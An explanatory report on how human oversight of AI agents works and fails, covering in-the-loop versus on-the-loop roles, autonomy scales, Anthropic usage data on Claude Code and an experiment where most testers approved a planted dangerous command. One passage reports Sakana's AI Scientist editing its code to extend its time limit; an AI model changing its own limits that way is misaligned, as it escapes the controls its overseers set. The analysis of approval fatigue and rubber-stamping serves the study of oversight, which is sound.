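# The role of humans in AI-supported work as systems become more autonomous

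## What does "human in the loop" mean, and what picture of work lies behind it?

A human in the loop is a person who must contribute to an automated system's work or approve it before it can go ahead. Engineers have used the term for decades, and it now appears in company guidelines, government policy and law as the usual answer to how people can keep control of artificial intelligence (AI). The term implies a picture of work in which people have the ideas, gather the data and give the instructions, a machine carries out the task, and people then check the result and answer for it.

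That picture suits software that waits for a command. AI agents, which moved into daily use during 2025 and 2026, break a goal into steps and carry them out with software tools. An agent asked to write a market report may choose the sources, write the program that analyses the figures and draft the text before anyone looks at the work. How much of the older picture still applies depends partly on what "in the loop" means, because people use the phrase both for workers who label photographs and for officers who authorise the use of weapons.

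### What an AI agent is

Most current agents are built around a large language model, which produces text in reply to text. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer by Passi and Singh that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes how builders join the model to an "action layer". The user states a goal, and the model interprets it and turns it into a plan. The action layer carries out the plan by running code, editing files, browsing websites or calling other services. The user then receives an output and a record of what the agent did.

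An agent can change its plan as it works. The model picks a step, the surrounding software performs it, and the model uses the result to pick the next step. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) therefore treats an agent as four things together: the model, the "harness" (the software that supplies tools, memory and permissions), the environment in which it acts, and the user or institution that delegates authority to it. Changing the harness can change what the same model achieves, so claims about what "the model" can do are often about all four parts together.

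A chatbot answers each query with one output, which the user can read before using it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, contrast this with agents, which produce a stream of intermediate actions faster than anyone can properly review them. The same model can power either product, depending on what the builders connect it to.

Older automation also acts on the world, often without human approval. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), distinguishes automatic machines from autonomous ones. An automatic machine, such as a robot arm painting a car, runs a fixed sequence in a structured setting, while an autonomous one works in an open setting and adjusts to what its sensors register. In Passi and Singh's account, language-model agents go further because users hand over discretion as well as action, so the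 agent works out which procedure to follow. They give the example of The AI Scientist, a research agent that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When experiments exceeded its testers' time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit when it should have made the experiments faster. A painting robot cannot fail this way because its engineers chose the procedure beforehand.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. In practice, this means how much the agent decides and does between human contributions. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from capability and from the range of tools an agent has. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can run unsupervised, while a far more capable one may stop and ask before every step. On this view, a stronger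 model does not by itself remove the person from the work, because that is the developer's decision. Feng and colleagues acknowledge, though, that the common practice of testing agents on tasks they must finish alone encourages developers to design for that.

### In, on and out of the loop

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives the clearest test for distinguishing "in the loop" from "on the loop". A person is in the loop if no output can take effect without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the system produces its output by default and the person can prevent, change or override it. The paper compares the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

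Whether a person is "in the loop" or "on the loop" depends on what the system does if they do nothing. If a payment waits until a manager clicks, the manager is in the loop, even if they click by reflex. If the payment goes out at five o'clock unless the manager objects, the manager is on the loop, however closely they are watching. People are "out of the loop" when the system runs without any human input.

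One person can hold several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux imagine a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too quickly for anyone to intervene. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. For braking, the driver can at most adjust the sensitivity in advance, which Baum and Laux also count as on-the-loop control, along with live monitoring and periodic review of logs. Of these three, only live monitoring can change a decision while the system is making it. Baum and Laux suggest that setting limits beforehand may still work for agents that act too fast to watch, but they leave the full argument for other work.

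None of these positions guarantees good supervision. Human oversight means supervising a system so that people notice its failures and deal with them, which also takes information, ability and authority. Baum and Laux read Article 14 of the EU AI Act as requiring this kind of oversight more than a mere position in the process. Human Rights Watch similarly counted some weapons systems with a human on the loop as effectively out of the loop, because the supervision was so limited.

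### Where the phrase comes from

Mitchell and colleagues trace the term to three fields: aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning.

In the control of aircraft and industrial plants, the loop was a literal feedback loop. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) illustrates it with a technician who regulates an industrial oven. The technician reads the temperature, decides whether it is right, adjusts the heat and checks again. A thermostat can close the same loop with nobody present. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied the cases in between, where a person directs an underwater vehicle remotely and a computer handles part of the work. Aviation researchers later gave the phrase a second sense. According to Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) in *Humanwashing*, when these researchers described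 operators as "out of the loop", they mainly meant that the operators no longer knew what state the system was in, regardless of who held the controls.

In weapons policy, "in the loop" came to mean that a machine needs a human's permission to act. Human Rights Watch distinguished in 2012 between weapons with a human in the loop, which select targets and fire only on a human command, and weapons with a human on the loop, which do so by themselves under an operator who can override them. By then the US Air Force was already predicting a move from humans in the loop to humans on the loop. The operator's ability to override could be very limited in practice. The military analyst Peter W. Singer wrote that an operator of the C-RAM, an American system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, had half a second to overrule the machine and that few would be willing to.

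Current US policy does not require a person in the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the Defense Department's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person can exercise this judgement by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then picks its own targets. The directive never uses the phrase "human in the loop", and an article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, describes the omission as intentional.

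In machine learning, the person in the loop supplied data. *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop* (2023) describes active learning, in which the system ranks unlabelled examples by how much each would help it learn, and a person labels the highest-ranked ones for use as training data. The aim is to use as little of the person's time as possible. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024) objects that this treats people as labelling oracles or sources of domain knowledge.

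Someone who uses an agent at work today inherits all three roles. Mitchell and colleagues describe a user who has to prevent harm, authorise consequential actions and produce feedback from which later models may learn. These roles are hard to combine, because a labeller responds to what the system presents, while a supervisor is most useful when raising a question about something it left out.

Wilson and colleagues would prefer to drop the loop metaphor for decision systems. In the oven or the underwater vehicle, instructions flow back to where the information came from. In a typical decision system, information arrives from many sources and the decision does not routinely return to them, so there is no loop for a person to be in. They call the reassuring use of "human in the loop" "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. Their argument about the missing return path applies less to agents,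 which act and then observe the result. Their complaint that the phrase is vague still applies fully, because a loop's existence doesn't show that a person can see into it or stop it.

### People supply content, machines execute

The picture of work behind the phrase is a division of labour. People supply the content, meaning the ideas, data, instructions and judgement, and machines execute. The US Labor Department's AI literacy framework gives workers a version of it. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) puts forward a more generous version, in which AI provides analysis and data-driven solutions while people keep the final decision and the judgements of value. Analysis has already crossed to the machine's side there, which suggests that the picture contains several claims that need separate testing:

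- **Origination.** The ideas, the data and the choice of approach come from people.
- **Execution.** The machine carries out what a person has specified.
- **Answerability.** A person answers for the result.

When a manager dictates a letter, the manager composes it, a typist types it, and the manager signs it. Someone who gives a ghostwritten speech is still responsible for every word, but the ghostwriter wrote most of them. Much work with AI agents is more like the speech, because the user provides a goal and the agent may supply the plan, the sources and the wording.

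The execution claim can fail too, and sometimes the roles reverse. Feng and colleagues describe agents that ask the user for help when they reach a login screen or need a software key. The person then performs a small step in the agent's plan.

Answerability is the most durable of the claims, because an institution can hold a person responsible regardless of what they did. Passi and Singh warn that people may remain formally accountable for outcomes while losing sight of how decisions were made. They may then become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for failures of a system they had little control over. A signature on a piece of work is therefore poor evidence that the signer originated or understood it.

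### From a yes-or-no loop to scales

Designers once assigned each task to either the human or the machine. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explains that researchers moved to intermediate levels of automation because they hoped operators who stayed involved would cope better when the automation failed. The best-known scale of these levels goes back to Sheridan and Verplank. The table paraphrases its ten levels from a later version reproduced in Gawron's *Automation in Aviation* (2019).

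| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
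| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

Baum and Laux point to a break between levels 5 and 6 of the scale. If the person says nothing, the system doesn't act at level 5 but does at level 6, so this is where the person moves from in the loop to on it. The descriptions of level 7 and above include no veto and differ only in what the person learns afterwards.

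A single number for the level of automation also doesn't show which part of the work the machine has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions, each of which can be automated to a different level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing it. A medical system might gather and analyse test results almost unaided but leave the choice of treatment wholly to the doctor. In the content-and-execution picture, implementation is highly automated and people are in charge of the other three functions, whereas an agent can be highly automated in all four.

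The five levels of Feng and colleagues' 2025 scale are named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts these levels, with stricter governance at the higher ones.

To measure an agent's level on the scale, Feng and colleagues propose running it on test tasks without human help, then adding help until it reaches a set success rate. This fits poorly with their own definition, because an agent that never asks for anything but often fails would be rated less autonomous than it was designed to be. Zhu and Cai object to any single scale and would separately describe how much authority an agent has, how long its goals and permissions last, and how directly its actions affect the outside world. Mitchell and colleagues add that such scales name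 the user's role without accounting for the mental effort it takes. The five roles are still a good way to see what changes for the person at work, provided the stakes are described as well.

### One reconciliation in five roles

Suppose an accountant is closing the books for the month. The company's ledger shows a bank balance of $84,200, but the bank statement shows $86,050. Three items explain the $1,850 gap: a $2,500 cheque that a supplier has not yet cashed, a $50 bank fee that nobody entered in the ledger, and a $600 payment with no invoice on file. The cheque needs no entry and the fee needs a routine one. The $600 payment calls for judgement, since the invoice could be late or the payment could be a mistake or a fraud. In every version of this example, the agent has the same model, request and access to the ledger, bank records and invoices.

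**Operator.** The accountant runs the job and asks the agent for help with tasks such as suggesting matching transactions or searching the invoices for a payee's name. The accountant sees every line, chooses the order of work, decides what the $600 is and posts the entries. The agent does little that would need stopping, because no suggestion takes effect until the accountant accepts it.

As a **collaborator**, the accountant shares both the planning and the work with the agent. The agent drafts a list of steps. The accountant rewrites it, gives the agent several hundred routine transactions to match, and handles the $600 payment personally. They share a worksheet, so the accountant can watch the matches appear, correct any of them and take over the agent's part at any time.

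When the accountant is a **consultant**, the agent leads. It proposes a plan, does the matching and asks the accountant questions, such as whether the company has dealt with this payee before. The accountant sees the plan and the working document, and makes decisions by answering questions and commenting. The accountant can still pause the agent or have it redo a step, but may not be able to edit its entries or take over directly. Much depends on what the agent asks. If it wrongly takes the payee for a regular supplier, it may never ask about the $600.

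**Approver.** Before the work starts, the accountant sets a rule that any entry above $500 needs approval. The agent shows its plan for information only, treats the cheque as outstanding and posts the $50 fee. It then asks for approval to record the $600 as office equipment. The accountant sees this one proposed entry and can stop it. Under Baum and Laux's test, the accountant is in the loop for the $600, while the only control over the $50 was the rule set beforehand. Any suspicion of fraud has to come from the accountant, who sees a form that already says "office equipment". Feng and colleagues list meaningless rubber-stamping among the unsolved problems at this level.

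**Observer.** The agent matches the transactions, settles on an explanation for the $600, posts the entries and writes up the reconciliation. The accountant can read the activity log but cannot give any input, and the only control is an emergency switch that shuts down everything the agent is doing. If the run takes two minutes and the accountant opens the log the next morning, it is too late to use the switch. The accountant can still reverse a wrong ledger entry by hand, but if the agent could also pay suppliers, the money might be gone. The same accountant still has to sign the reconciliation, as in the other four versions.

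## Who now decides what when people work with AI agents?

When people work with coding agents, they usually decide what to do and the agent usually decides how to do it. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

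A planning decision is a choice about what to do, which approach to take or what counts as finished. An execution decision is a choice about how to carry out a step, such as which file to change or which command to run. In the bank reconciliation, asking for the cause of the $1,850 gap is a planning decision, and choosing how to match several hundred transactions is an execution decision. Recording the $600 payment as office equipment is harder to classify because it looks like a bookkeeping step but settles the only question that called for judgement.

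### How Anthropic counted the decisions

The sessions came from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each session's transcript, listed the meaningful decisions, and sorted them into planning and execution. It then credited each decision to the user or to Claude. The 70% and 20% are the user's shares of planning and execution decisions, averaged across sessions.

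Anthropic also counted Claude's actions after each prompt, which requires no judgement about who decided what. A typical session had about four rounds of prompt and response. Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average, such as reading a file or running a command, and sometimes more than 100. These counts fit the scores. Claude took about eight actions per prompt in sessions where the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 where Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

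The scores give every decision equal weight. In a session that matches the averages, with 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, the user would make seven of the planning decisions and eight of the execution decisions, or 15 out of 50. Those 15 may include everything important, such as the goal and the test for success. But if one of Claude's 35 is a wrong assumption that changes the result, the user has less control than you would expect from someone who made 70% of the planning decisions. The model that reads the transcript may also miss choices that neither side spelled out, which would probably understate Claude's share.

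Anthropic checked some of the model's other labels against automatic records. More than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as writing or changing code did contain code changes. There is no such record of who made a decision, and Anthropic acknowledges that the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard.

### Knowing the subject counts for more than knowing how to code

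The same study rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The model based its rating on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and who tended to correct whom. The rating depends little on job title. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language is a beginner at that task. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they tell Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notice the month-end case that the script gets wrong.

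| | Novice | Users with more expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's actions per prompt | about 5 | about 12 (expert) |
| Words of output per prompt | about 600 | about 3,200 (expert) |
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate to expert) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate to expert) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| Abandoned after trouble with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

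A session counts as a "verified success" if the model rated the user's aim as achieved and found at least one piece of concrete evidence, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the task, or the user's explicit confirmation. "Trouble" covers errors, failed tests, repeated attempts and signs of frustration. Success rates are compared between sessions on similar work, of similar estimated value, in the same month and by users in the same broad occupational group.

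People who know a subject well hand the agent more work per instruction. Most of the gain in success comes between the novice and intermediate levels of expertise, which suggests that a working knowledge of the subject is enough for most purposes.

Training as a programmer made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. The ten largest occupational groups all came within seven percentage points of the software group, and managers scored slightly above it. Anthropic suggests that managers may be good at directing an agent, or may be more likely to write that they got what they wanted.

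The expertise results have a similar problem. The ratings of expertise and success come from the same transcripts, and users who give precise instructions and corrections may also leave clearer evidence of how the session ended. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because novices also do worse on partial success, which doesn't require hard evidence. Still, the expertise ratings are a model's impressions, which are weaker evidence than a test of what users know.

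Over the seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the combined share for writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%. Anthropic estimated what each task would cost on a freelance marketplace, and by that rough measure the average session's value rose by 27%.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

By default, Claude Code shows an approval prompt before each action, but users can let it run without one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. By Baum and Laux's test, users in these automatically approved sessions have moved from in the loop to on the loop, because the agent acts unless they step in.

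Users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. A turn is the stretch of work between one prompt and the next stop. Anthropic interprets the increase as a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something needs redirecting. The Decoder, a technology news site, played down the difference, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the numbers, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but about 91% of turns were still uninterrupted.

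Other explanations are possible too. The product starts everyone on manual approval, so some of the shift may be people changing a setting they never wanted. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. People who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the tool enough to keep using it. Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, went from 5.4 interventions per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

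The reasons people interrupt Claude show more about what they contribute. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction, at 32%. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. In 7% of cases the user had received enough help to continue alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they changed the requirements. These figures don't show how many dangerous actions people catch. Measuring that requires comparing human approval directly with an automated check.

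Claude also stopped on its own, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. A user who picks one makes a planning decision, but Claude has already chosen the question and the options. This is the consultant's position in the five-role scheme, and here too the user may never hear about a choice that the agent treats as obvious. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

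Beyond its own coding product, Anthropic examined 998,481 individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Some human involvement appeared in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Overall, 73% of actions appeared to have a human in the loop "in some way". This standard is much looser than Baum and Laux's, and the 73% is an upper bound because the labelling model sometimes labelled actions as involving a person when none was involved. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but these could still include serious mistakes. Anthropic could not see whether customers had other checks in place.

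### Agents wait while people run out of time to read

People at Anthropic now direct far more agent work than they can follow. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) studied the company's workforce. According to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026), the study used personnel records, agent logs, calendars, internal messages, the scorecards that managers fill in after job interviews, and interviews with 17 employees.

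By August 2026, the agents that employees directed in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour of human work. In the research teams the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. Total agent hours had first exceeded human hours in March. That total included agents running on their own as well as those directed by employees, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. But an hour of agent time is not equal to an hour of a person's work, and one person can run several agents at once. The ratio indicates how much activity each person has to supervise, but it is weak evidence of who contributed more.

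*An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents in interactive sessions spent 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is the bottleneck. But an idle agent is a problem only if someone needed its output sooner. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), a commentary by a software engineer, points out that the study doesn't examine whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business.

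Reading time is a firmer limit. The study estimated how long an employee would need to read a week's output from their own agents at 250 words a minute. Hochstein reports 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal, policy and trust, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. The last figure is about 6.4 million words per employee and exceeds the 168 hours in a week, so most of what these agents write must go unread by people. Much of it may not need a human reader, since it includes routine output from intermediate steps. But a person or a program has to choose which parts people will see.

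The agents are poor at helping with that choice. One engineer compared them to children who demand help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. Employees have responded by managing the agents and building tools to keep track of them, which the study calls "meta-work". Some have built an agent that sorts other agents' requests, some write specifications for multi-agent jobs, and some have one agent review another's output. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026) mistakenly describes this as a share of employees' time.

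The median employee's meeting time also rose by 20% in a year, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, partly because the company grew. It rose by 16% among technical staff who manage nobody, which may mean that people's work has shifted towards agreeing on what to do.

Output rose as well. In the study, the 192 engineers who had adopted agents added much more code than the 74 who had not. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* reports that engineers deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than code written by people. This is only partly reassuring, because engineers chose when to adopt agents, so the two groups may have differed from the start, and code that nobody reads closely may survive because its faults have gone unnoticed.

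Hiring has changed along with the work. Managers at one AI company now put more weight on autonomy and judgement and less on technical knowledge and implementation. The junior share of new technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9%. This shift need not conflict with the June study's finding that expertise in the task improves results, because that study measured how well users of all kinds understood the task in front of them, not what managers look for in applicants.

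Anthropic has an interest in showing that agents are productive. Bot Mutiny cites a Guardian report that outside researchers questioned the study's motives and framing ahead of a possible stock-market listing. Anthropic is also an unusual workplace, because employees get early access to its models and one described "eternal pressure" to use Claude for everything. Its figures are best treated as a case study of heavy use.

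### Other companies, other agents

Interviews with customers give a more varied picture. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, including trucking firms, law firms, hedge funds and manufacturers. The researchers chose the companies for variety, as Faisal explains in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026), so the interviews cannot show how common any practice is in the wider economy.

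Several cases match the finding about domain knowledge. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the interviews, describes a quality inspector at a chemical plant who had never programmed but built a tool to monitor filtration rates. A former airport operations manager also built software to track vehicles. These new programmers knew what the software had to do, and the agent supplied nearly everything else. Some did not know their programs were in Python until Claude told them.

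The operations director of a large law firm considered building a recruitment dashboard with an agent but gave up the idea after working out the costs. Huxiu presents the case as part of a wider question about who will maintain software that non-specialists create with an agent.

Using agents can also shift the work of judging onto colleagues. Interviewees described "Claude grenades", long AI-generated documents that a heavy user sends to others to deal with. One IT team received seven pages of instructions. At another company, the chief investment officer found that an AI-generated financial forecast rested on outdated assumptions. The sender may have made the planning decisions, but the recipient has to work out what the document means and whether it is right.

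Some employers have redesigned jobs around these limits. *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks* (Cawley, 2026) quotes a description of one such policy, which moved people towards work that AI "can't yet accomplish". A job defined this way has to change as the models improve. At Anthropic, a product design team that used to write short text for the website handed that task to Claude in spring 2026 and moved on to writing prompts and tests for the model.

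OpenAI, a rival developer, has published data on its agent, Codex. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Each week, more than 10% of users run three or more agents at once. The share of individual users who hand over at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours has risen nearly tenfold since the start of the year. 26.6% of users employ "skills", which are reusable instructions for complex workflows. Someone who writes a skill decides once how a job should be done and then makes fewer decisions each time an agent does it.

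The Codex study does not count planning and execution decisions, so it can't confirm Anthropic's figures of 70% and 20%. It does show that longer delegations and parallel agents also occur outside Claude. The study also covers people who aren't programmers, and OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that other knowledge workers make up about 20% of users. The Next Web points out that these figures, like Anthropic's, come from the company that sells the product. Johnston and colleagues analysed samples of between 0.1% and 4% of active users and used automated classifiers to label the users' work.

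Academic researchers have begun to examine such records, though the developers still hold the data. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and a third institution studied roughly 250,000 Claude conversations. In more than half, people delegated consequential tasks, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026). This suggests that people don't keep all the important work for themselves.

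### How much more could agents take on?

Agents can probably handle longer tasks than most people give them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic reported this estimate in February 2026.

In the February study, the median turn in everyday Claude Code use lasted about 45 seconds. Even at the peak in January, only about one turn in a thousand ran longer than roughly 45 minutes. Anthropic compared such figures with METR's estimate and concluded that models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

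The two figures are only loosely comparable. METR's hours are the time a person would need, while Anthropic's minutes are the time the agent ran, and an agent may finish a person's day of work in far less than a day. METR's tests also involve no interruptions and no real consequences. A 50% success rate is a sensible basis for comparing models, but an employer who needs the work to be right has good reason to check in earlier.

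### From content to goals and criteria

In the older picture, people supply the ideas and data and choose the approach. That is still partly true, since Claude Code users make most of the planning decisions, but much of the content now comes from the agent. The chemical-plant inspector contributed knowledge of filtration and a purpose for the tool, while Claude wrote the code and even chose the programming language. The accountant in Anthropic's example provides the rules that a correct reconciliation must follow, then notices when the script breaks one.

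People therefore increasingly supply goals, criteria and subject knowledge, but Claude supplies some of these too. It made about 30% of the planning decisions, which include deciding what counts as finished, and it often drew up the options users chose from.

Users left about 80% of the execution decisions to Claude, so it is less accurate to say that the machine carries out what a person has specified. This does not necessarily mean that users lost control. A client can tell an architect how many bedrooms a house needs without specifying the wiring. But the client can rely on the architect's training and on building inspectors, while an agent's user may be the only check on the work.

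That check is unusually easy in software, because people can run a program to see whether it works. Claude Code users work overwhelmingly on software, and software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's wider sample. In law, medicine or finance, checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it. Some law firms in the interview study now have junior lawyers review AI drafts alongside senior colleagues, so that the juniors still develop the judgement they once gained from drafting. Usage records cannot show whether such arrangements preserve people's skills.

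### Agents that take instructions from other agents

Anthropic's 70% figure covers only sessions in which a person was present and writing prompts. The June study excluded non-interactive use, where agents run on a schedule or inside another program, which Anthropic says is a substantial share of activity. People probably make a smaller share of the decisions in non-interactive use, since nobody is present while the agent works.

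*Most of our Claude spend went on agents talking to each other* (SoluTerminal, 2026) reports what triggered a small software company's spending on Claude from 1 to 8 November. Messages from other agents triggered 57% of the spending, and people triggered about 20%. The company had not known these proportions until it asked its agents to investigate. The figures cover one firm for about a week, and they measure computing use rather than decisions. But an agent that gets its task from another agent receives the first agent's version of the human's goal, including anything that agent added and missing anything it left out.

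## Do people catch an agent's dangerous actions when asked to approve each one?

People mostly don't catch them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among a coding agent's routine requests. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). A week after publishing these figures, Anthropic began to make the check, rather than the user, the default reviewer in Claude Code.

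### How approval prompts work

An approval prompt stops an agent and asks a person to allow one action. The accountant in the approver's role got a single prompt, about the $600 entry, but a coding agent can produce hundreds in a session. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code in manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run commands on the computer or reach the network. The user can allow the action, refuse it, or tell the agent to stop asking about similar ones. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, Codex users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session.

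Approval prompts may not give users enough information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever code the script contains.

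In 80 of the reports, users had let actions run without approval prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with the prompts bypassed. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written standing rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost any command.

### Why attention to prompts falls

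*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on browser warnings and phone permissions, which found that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. Studies of Android phones also found that users paid little attention to permission requests and often misunderstood them. When people who supervise agents become less attentive through repetition, this is called approval fatigue.

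The requests are also nearly always harmless, so a person who approves them without reading will usually be right, and nothing alerts them when they are wrong. Reviewing them properly takes a lot of what psychologists call "vigilance", the ability to stay alert for a signal that seldom comes.

Approval prompts also interrupt other work. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a faster tool. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with another task. This applies to people who use an agent to free up time for other work.

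Finally, the agent has already chosen the action by the time the person sees it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related effect called anchoring, in which people agree with an AI system's decision more often if they see it before forming their own.

Researchers knew about these problems long before AI agents existed. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system can do by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when needed. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) trace the same pattern through later experiments on complacency and studies of drivers asked to take over from an automated car. People who supervise a competent machine tend to become slow and disengaged, and to approve its actions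 by reflex.

### One planted command for each tester

Anthropic recruited testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

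Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people refused six commands that the check allowed. The other numbers are calculated by subtraction.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command ran only when both the person and the check allowed it, they would stop 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%) and let 110 through. That is 0.6 percentage points more than the check stops alone, and 76 points more than the person stops alone.

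A second reviewer is most valuable when they notice what the first one misses. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the check allowed. If they had refused 13.6% of them, they would have caught about 16. This suggests that the commands the check got wrong were also harder for people to recognise.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The check's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison doesn't follow the same people as they tire. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking the fastest from the start.

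Fatigue also can't explain why about five in six testers approved the command early on. Shorter sessions and regular breaks might bring the refusal rate back up to 17%, which would still be far too low to rely on.

### When one request in a thousand is dangerous

The experiment gave every tester a dangerous command. Such commands are much rarer in ordinary work, which affects both what reviewers experience and what their approval rates mean. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a developer who answers 50 prompts a day would see a dangerous one every four working weeks on average.

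At the testers' average rate, the developer would stop one or two of the ten. At the rate for long sessions, the developer would stop one across every two such batches of 10,000. The check, which catches 89%, would stop about nine of the ten.

The check would also block some safe actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's employees. At that rate, it would block about 40 of the 9,990 safe requests, so roughly four out of five blocks would be mistakes. These mistakes are tolerable because Claude usually finds another way to do the job after a block, whereas a wrongly approved command might delete a customer database.

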